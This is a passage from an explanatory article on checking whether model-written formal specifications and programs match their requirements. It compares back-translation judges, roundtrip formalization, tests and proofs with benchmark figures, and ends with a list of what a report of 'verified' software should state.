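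For `remove_front`, the translator wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one". The judge compared this with a requirement to remove the front element and rejected the contract.

To measure how well this works, the researchers assembled 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formula: 362 in Dafny, 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. The Dafny pairs come from textbook programs and the others from problems in the Putnam mathematics competition. Most of the unfaithful pairs were made by deliberately introducing an error into a correct pair, for example by changing a number or negating a theorem.

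A judge could score well on a benchmark built only this way by noticing which formulas look edited, without understanding any of them. The benchmark therefore also includes 1,029 rewrites that change the formula but not its meaning, such as replacing P with "not not P" or merging two postconditions into one. They make up more than half of the 1,854 faithful pairs. Dafny and Lean proved that the rewrites in their own languages are equivalent to the originals, while the rewrites in Isabelle and Rocq follow general rules of logic.

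The main score is macro recall, the average of two shares: faithful pairs accepted and unfaithful pairs rejected. With α and β measured on specifications instead of programs, this is

macro recall = (β + 1 − α) / 2

The table gives macro recall as a percentage. On this measure, a checker that accepts everything scores 50%, even if 90% of the pairs are faithful and its plain accuracy is 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 translated, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged.

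| Procedure | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call that sees both sides | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with advice | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formula | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The advice lists harmless rewrites and common kinds of error. The claimcheck judge gets the same list, so the second row is the fairer comparison. The gain over that row is 4.2 to 6.0 points. When the translator was given the requirement, the share of unfaithful pairs that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points, which supports withholding the requirement from the translator.

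An average of two rates can improve even when one of them gets worse. On Dafny, claimcheck improved both rates. On Lean, it accepted about 87% of faithful statements, up from 70% for the single call with advice, but it also accepted 11.6% of unfaithful ones, up from 4.1%. The ratio of these acceptance rates, β/α, therefore fell from about 17 to 7.5. If 60% of all statements were faithful, about 92% of those claimcheck accepted would be faithful, compared with 96% for the single call. A user who mainly wants to avoid unfaithful Lean statements would do better with the single call, although it would reject more faithful ones.

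The choice of judge mattered more than the procedure. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 in a single call without advice. Back-translation raised its score by 0.6 to 3.9 points, to within a point of its score with advice. Two weaker judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained 6 to 27 points over a single call without advice. These comparisons used the version of claimcheck whose judge also sees the formula, so they don't show whether the better version would have helped Gemini more.

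The benchmark is also fairly easy. In Isabelle, 92% of the unfaithful pairs state the opposite of the original theorem, as do 83% in Rocq. Every formula is short, and planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make. In an earlier round of tests, claimcheck's prompts included the names of the pairs, which revealed how each pair was made. The researchers removed this information and discarded the old results.

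### When back-translation loses

Yu and colleagues found the opposite a year earlier. They compared ways of judging Lean translations of problems from China's college entrance exam. Direct judging had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85, and back-translation scored 0.65. According to Amster and colleagues, models wrote the Lean statements, people labelled them, and DeepSeek-V3 carried out both procedures.

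The two studies differ in their models, prompts, errors and scores, so neither refutes the other. A weak judge does not seem to explain the difference in results, since weaker judges gained most from claimcheck. The translation step is a more likely cause. One of the faulty exam translations adds up the terms numbered 0 to n − 1 instead of 1 to n. A translator could reasonably call this "the sum of the first n terms", which would hide the error. Claimcheck's planted errors may remain visible after translation more often, since it is hard to describe a negated theorem without revealing the negation.

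LeanScorer was the best method in the exam study, at 0.92. It splits the problem into its assumptions and conclusions, and a model rates how well the Lean statement captures each one. A single major mismatch reduces the total score to zero. *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) compared LeanScorer with an ordinary judge, using DeepSeek-V3.2 for both. People judged 95.6% of the statements LeanScorer accepted to be faithful, compared with 86.2% of those the ordinary judge accepted. Checking one clause at a time therefore appears useful whether or not the judge reads a back-translation.

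### Formalizing twice

A solver can replace the judge if there are two formulas to compare. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) had a model turn a legal rule into a formula, translate the formula back into English, and turn that English into a second formula. An SMT solver then searched for a situation in which the two formulas give different results. If it found one, a model identified the first faulty step, repaired it and repeated the later steps, for up to three rounds.

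The researchers applied this to 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. As a separate check, a small language model compared each original rule with its back-translation and flagged pairs that seemed unrelated or contradictory, which the researchers call drift. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Rules | Model | Formulas equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair | Drift when equivalent | Drift when not |
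|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 85.3 | 9.4 | 13.6 |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 82.7 | 13.7 | 34.6 |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 85.7 | 24.2 | 45.5 |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 66.2 | 77.9 | 20.0 | 37.5 |

GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first one. When Claude handled this task for it, the share of equivalent formulas rose to 90.7% for traffic and 94.7% for wildlife.

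Drift was about twice as common when the formulas were not equivalent, but the evidence is weak. Only 75 of the final pairs were not equivalent, and 23 of those drifted. The model that flags drift is also unreliable on legal text, and no one labelled the formulas by hand, so the study gives no value for α. Across all the repair methods, about 16% of rules with equivalent formulas still drifted.

Two equivalent formulas can contain the same mistake. Amrollahi and colleagues give the example of a first formula that omits a condition, which the second then omits as well. This is expected when the later steps work properly, because an accurate translation of a wrong formula preserves the error, and so does an accurate encoding of that translation. The `remove_front` contract is translated as "all elements except the last one", which is encoded as `a[0..a.Length - 1]` again, and the solver reports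 that the two formulas are equivalent.

The solver therefore can't detect an error confined to the first step, which is the one the user cares about. Disagreement is still a useful warning because some rules are hard to translate at every step. The rules that no method could repair often had exceptions, nested conditions or limits that depended on something else. Catching an error in the first step requires comparing the back-translation with the original rule, as claimcheck does.

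Another option is to write both formulas directly from the requirement, in separate sessions or with different models. The formulas will still agree if both writers misread the requirement the same way, but a disagreement may show that the requirement is ambiguous. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses conflicting encodings to find such ambiguities. With Lahiri's request to remove duplicates from a list, for example, one formula might require keeping one copy of each repeated number, while the other requires removing every copy. A solver could return the list [2, 2], for which the first formula allows only [2] and the second only [].

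### Having a person read it

Only the user can say which of those two results is right. A question about one small list is much easier to answer than a question about two formulas, and the user doesn't need to know how to read logic. Some tools for specifying how systems behave over time already show the user an example on which two readings differ and let the user choose which reading to keep.

Anyone reading the whole formula should list each condition in the requirement and look for the clause that expresses it. In the rectangle problem, the reader would look for a clause requiring the result to be the best one and find only a definition that no other part of the formula uses.

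Reading an encoding is slow, and experts make mistakes, as when reviewers rated the specification for shared elements "strong". Amrollahi and colleagues also consider checking by hand impractical at scale for long encodings such as the Texas rules, which use close to 200 defined terms. They still advise that a qualified expert review any formula before someone uses it in a safety-critical system, even if it passed their check.

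### What the proof inherits

All of these procedures except an equivalence proof use tests, a model's judgement or a person's reading to check that the formula matches the requirement. An equivalence proof compares the formula with a reference, which someone accepted by one of those same means. Errors in these checks therefore limit what a later proof can show about the requirement.

In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, the model judge accepted 359 specifications, of which 49 (14%) had failed a test. If a perfect verifier then proved a program correct against each of the 359, all the proofs would be valid, but at least 49 would concern a specification that does not match the requirement. Some of those programs might still be right, for instance if the specification's only fault was to require something extra that the program happens to do, but the proof alone would not establish this.

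A second proof kernel or a verified compiler would not change the 14%. Running the specifications on the test cases would remove those 49, but the other 310 have passed only a finite set of examples. The 3/n rule does not give an error rate for them either, because contestants chose many of the cases to break programs.

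## Choosing and combining checks

The right check depends on the output, on what a mistake would cost, and on what the user can afford.

| | Model's judgement | Tests | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The model's reading of the requirement | Expected results or rules for chosen inputs | A formula |
| Inputs covered | No definite set | Those the tests run | All that satisfy the precondition |
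| Usual error | Accepts wrong answers, especially its own | Misses untested faults; rejects right programs if too specific | Finds no proof for many right programs; accepts wrong ones if the formula is unfaithful |
| Meaning of a rejection | The output needs another look | The program and the expected result disagree | Often only that the prover found no proof |
| What the user must trust | The model | The test oracle, the choice of inputs and the test machine | The specification, the verifier and the assumptions about the machine |
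| Cost | A few model calls | Mostly the work of finding expected results | A specification and a proof, which can take hours or weeks |
| Outputs it can handle | Anything people can describe | Programs, and answers with a key | Programs and arguments that someone can state in logic |

The row on errors describes tendencies, with exceptions. For example, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct graph colouring in the self-check study by Stechly and colleagues.

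Much of the work of formal verification comes after the first proof succeeds. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler. Inc. Russia reports that Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to update it cautiously because audits take so long. Models have made proofs less work to write, but someone still has to review the specification whenever the requirement changes.

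### Comparisons on the same task

Wang and colleagues compared their model-written specifications with HoarePrompt, an informal method in which a model works through a program and describes in ordinary language what is true after each part. The procedure resembles a proof, but the model still judges, using these notes, whether the program meets the requirement.

The main score was balanced accuracy, calculated like the claimcheck study's macro recall, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the published results for HoarePrompt and for proof with the basic prompt, as well as the proof results recalculated from Frama-C's verdicts.

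| Model | Method | β (true positive rate) | α (false positive rate) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | HoarePrompt | 0.875 | 0.064 | 0.905 |
| | Proof, as published | 0.252 | 0.740 | 0.256 |
| | Proof, recalculated | 0.252 | 0.037 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | HoarePrompt | 0.605 | 0.202 | 0.702 |
| | Proof, as published | 0.146 | 0.754 | 0.196 |
| | Proof, recalculated | 0.146 | 0.092 | 0.527 |
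| DeepSeek-v4-pro | HoarePrompt | 0.785 | 0.249 | 0.768 |
| | Proof, as published | 0.156 | 0.758 | 0.199 |
| | Proof, recalculated | 0.156 | 0.076 | 0.540 |

The published scores for proof are far below what guessing would achieve because of how the paper counts false positives. Taken at face value, they would make a successful proof evidence against a program. The paper's α equals the share of wrong programs whose specification was not classified as correct, so it includes programs that Frama-C rejected. The proof figures also match the rates for all 1,403 programs, whereas HoarePrompt ran on only 557 of them because of its cost.

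HoarePrompt still does better after the recalculation, but by much less. With GPT-5.5, its acceptance multiplies the odds that a program is right by about 14, compared with 7 for a proof. Proof accepted fewer wrong programs with every model, but did worse overall because it also accepted so few right ones. Of the 500 right programs, GPT-5.5 wrote invalid specifications for 116, and Frama-C failed to prove another 258, sometimes because it reached its 30-second limit. The comparison counts all 374 as verdicts that the program is wrong. Someone who treated them as "no verdict" could use another check for those programs and still benefit from the proofs that succeeded.

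Token use alone isn't enough to choose between checks either. HoarePrompt used an average of 46,000 to 59,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per program, depending on the model. Writing a specification in a single attempt used 7,000 to 13,000, but the version with repair rounds used 53,000 to 111,000. A variant of HoarePrompt that spelled out the passes through each loop used two to four times as many tokens as the standard version and was less accurate with all three models.

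A comparison of ways to find bugs also favoured informal reasoning. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs in four open-source projects. All were logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule it should follow. Claude Mythos 5 used four methods, with and without a statement of the rule:

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when given the rule |
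|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing (running many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (exploring many inputs at once with formulas) | 0 | 2 |

In the last case, the model had found 13 bugs by reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. A bug counted only if the model supplied an input on which the faulty and repaired programs behaved differently, so even the informal methods relied on a computer to confirm bugs. Some newer models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, which may have raised some scores but does not explain why the same model found so many more bugs when given the rule. Stating the requirement precisely seems to help a reviewer at least as much as a better procedure does.

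When a requirement is already a precise rule, a program usually checks it better than a model does. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared the two on 120 tasks that agents had carried out in ordinary software. Programmed checks agreed with human verdicts on 113 tasks, and a model judge agreed on 95. The judge had to work from screenshots, while the programs could inspect the software's state directly. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026) found a similar difference for answers from model-written simulation programs. When a model judge and an automatic checker released the same number of answers, 1.1% of those released by the judge were wrong, compared with 0.2% of those released by the checker.

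### Choosing by task

**Factual prose.** Tests and proofs rarely apply to factual prose, so the user has to split the text into claims and compare them with sources. If a text makes 40 claims and the user checks ten at random, the chance of finding at least one error is 78% when five claims are wrong, but 25% when only one is. It therefore makes sense to check the most important claims first and sample the rest. A second model can suggest which claims look doubtful, but its approval is weak evidence unless that model consults the sources. If a conclusion has to follow from a particular text, such as a contract, a solver can expose a missing premise, although it will reject some conclusions that a sensible reader would accept.

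To check a calculation, a user should have a computer redo it or substitute the answer back into the problem. If redoing it would take too much computation, a randomised test may be enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) argue in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing an error, however the model responds. One of their examples is Freivalds' check of a matrix product.

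To check a claim that the matrix product AB equals C, the user picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. A right answer always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most 1/2. With 20 fresh random vectors, the chance that a wrong answer passes every time is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, these 20 checks take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion to compute AB by the standard method. The limit on repeated model checks does not apply here because the random draws make these checks independent, whatever the error is.

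**Ordinary code.** The user should first write a few expected results for cases where the requirement could mean different things. Property-based tests can then cover many more inputs. After that, a different model can review the code against a list of rules the code must obey, and the user can run any input that the reviewer predicts will fail. The program can also check its own results as it runs. For example, a sorting function might test its result against the order and count clauses before returning it. Lahiri points out that such runtime checks cover every execution, unlike tests, but slow the program down and detect a fault only when it occurs.

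**Safety-critical code.** Proof is worth the effort when a rare failure could do serious harm, especially if an attacker could search for the input that triggers it. The Signal project described earlier, in which experts reviewed every specification, is a reasonable example to follow. Tests on the real machine are still necessary.

A narrower proof may be enough for some code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs of security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ* (2026), Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions. One of the bugs Claude found took an input of nearly 64 MB and over 2 GB of memory to trigger, which ordinary tests would be unlikely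 to try. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a model of Linux. Like SafeJIT's proofs, they do not rule out wrong results.

**Mathematics.** The checks for a calculation also apply to a numerical answer. For an important theorem, or a proof too long to read, a Lean proof is the best choice, provided someone compares the formal statement with a trusted definition and lists the axioms it uses. If nobody can formalise the argument with reasonable effort, several separate reviews of its parts are better than one review of the whole, but they do not prove the result.

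### An example with 1,000 programs

To compare the choices, take an invented example in which a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 700 are right. A self-check has β = 0.95 and α = 0.4, and a test suite has β = 0.97 and α = 0.1. A prover finds proofs for 40% of the right programs, but it also accepts 4% of the wrong ones because their specifications are unfaithful. A separate check of the specifications removes three quarters of those false acceptances but also rejects a tenth of the right programs.

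| Check | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 300 | 70.0% |
| Self-check | 665 | 120 | 84.7% |
| Tests | 679 | 30 | 95.8% |
| Proof | 280 | 12 | 95.9% |
| Proof and faithfulness check | 252 | 3 | 98.8% |
| Tests and self-check, independent | 645 | 12 | 98.2% |
| Tests and proof, independent | 272 | 1 | 99.6% |
| Tests and proof, sharing every misreading | 272 | 12 | 95.8% |

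Here, the share of accepted programs that are right is almost the same for tests and proof, but tests accept more than twice as many programs. Proof looks better once someone has checked the specification, but tests alone still accept 427 more right programs and 27 more wrong ones. Tests are therefore the better choice unless accepting a wrong program does more than about 16 times as much harm as accepting a right one does good. The harm probably isn't that great for a script that renames photographs, but it easily could be for software that controls a medical device.

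Tests followed by a self-check also do well, at very little cost. But that row's figures depend on the self-check catching 60% of the errors that tests miss, the same share it catches of errors in general. The errors that tests miss are likely to be subtler. If the self-check accepted 80% of them, 24 wrong programs would remain and the share right would be 96.4%.

A user can keep programs that pass the tests but have no proof, and label them separately from those that have one. Of the 709 programs that pass the tests, 273 also have a proof, and 99.6% of those are right if the two checks are independent. Of the other 436, 93.4% are right. The separate labels show where further review would be most useful.

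### Combinations that add evidence

The last two rows of the table use the same checks and differ only in whether the checks miss the same errors. Tests and proofs tend to miss different errors when different people or models write them from the requirement.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured what tests add to proof. Their system writes a specification and a program in Dafny, proves that the program meets the specification, and translates the program into Rust. Of the programs with proofs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. The obvious explanation is that the specifications did not match the requirements, but errors in the translation or the tests could also have caused the failures.

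Other combinations mostly repeat the same judgement, for example when a model writes the code, the tests and the specification in one session. Asking that model whether the specification looks right adds little unless the procedure withholds information that would bias the answer, as claimcheck does.

A specification is more independent if its author has not seen the code, but the program may be harder to prove against it. Wang and colleagues gave models the requirement and only the first line of each correct program, which names its inputs. Frama-C then proved 9.3% of the programs, compared with 18.5% when the models also had the full code. Part of this loss is avoidable, because loop invariants depend on the code but the precondition and postcondition do not. A user can have one session write the precondition and postcondition from the requirement, then keep them unchanged while another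 session reads the code and writes the invariants. A wrong invariant can make the proof fail, but it can't weaken what a successful proof establishes, because the verifier has to prove the invariant too.

Tests can also extend a proof to code that is too complicated to verify. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system for proving that a particular language model produced a particular reply. The system includes two programs that check such proofs. The slower one, written in Lean, has a formal proof that it accepts only what the system's main theorem covers. The faster one, written in C++, has no such proof, but its results matched the Lean program's on every test. This is differential testing with a verified program as the oracle, which removes much of the usual doubt about the expected results.

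### How formal to be

Lahiri proposes choosing a level of formality to suit the need. The lowest level is a handful of tests for the points where a request is ambiguous. The next level is conditions that a program checks as it runs, followed by specifications that a verifier can prove. At the highest level, people describe what they want in a specialised language, and a verified tool generates the program from it. A system called 3DGen used this approach to produce programs that read 20 standard network formats.

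Even the lowest level can help a great deal. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri worked on, generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which result is right. If the user wants a program that finds the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. The answer settles whether to keep duplicates. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgements about model-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the effect is large, and users don't need to read formal logic.

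Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have a model prove its code correct than have people review the code, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again. This is a good reason to let models write proofs, but it does not apply to specifications, because no checker rejects a valid specification that describes the wrong behavior.

This is why Andronick and Klein, cited earlier, warn about a false sense of security. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program. Some software may have no complete specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that correctness is easier to define for a database than for a user interface, where it depends partly on taste.

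The objection has much less force when the aim is to find bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code had a model formalise some of Anthropic's software, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The model's specifications didn't have to be complete to be useful, because a developer could confirm each bug separately. An unfaithful specification wastes some time when it produces a false alarm, but it does more damage when someone takes a successful proof as evidence that the code is right. A model can therefore write specifications for finding bugs without an independent check, but a specification that supports a claim of correctness needs one.

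### What a report of "verified" should state

A program can be "verified" without any proof that its results are right. Vempaty and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that writes Dafny programs. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs it wrote for HumanEval, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved properties such as termination but not that the results were right. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in the separate specification, though this measure of quality is too strict because a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.

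Vempaty and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a rate of successful proofs also report whether the proofs refer to a specification, or whether the specification gives the right verdict on test cases, and preferably both. Keles suggests dropping the phrase "formally verified software" and naming the properties that someone has proved. A useful report would state:

- the requirement in ordinary language, and the exact property that the proof or tests concern;
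- who or what wrote the specification or tests, and whether they had seen the code;
- how someone checked that the specification is faithful, and what that check found;
- which version of the program the check covers, and whether it covers the source code or the compiled program;
- which inputs it covers, and whether a proof also shows that the program finishes;
- the tools, axioms and assumptions that a reader has to trust;
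- how many attempts the model made, and what happened to outputs that received no verdict;
- what the check leaves out, such as speed, security or behaviour on other machines.

If the report gives error rates, it should also say which outputs they come from and what the denominators are.

A short report of this kind for the sorting program could read: "Dafny proved that, for every finite list of integers, the source code of version 2 of this function finishes and returns the same integers in increasing order, each as often as in the input. The user wrote both conditions on the output before seeing the program and tried them on eight lists, including [3, 1, 3, 2]. The model needed three attempts at the proof and did not change the conditions. The proof assumes that Dafny, the compiler and the processor work correctly, and it does not cover running time or memory."
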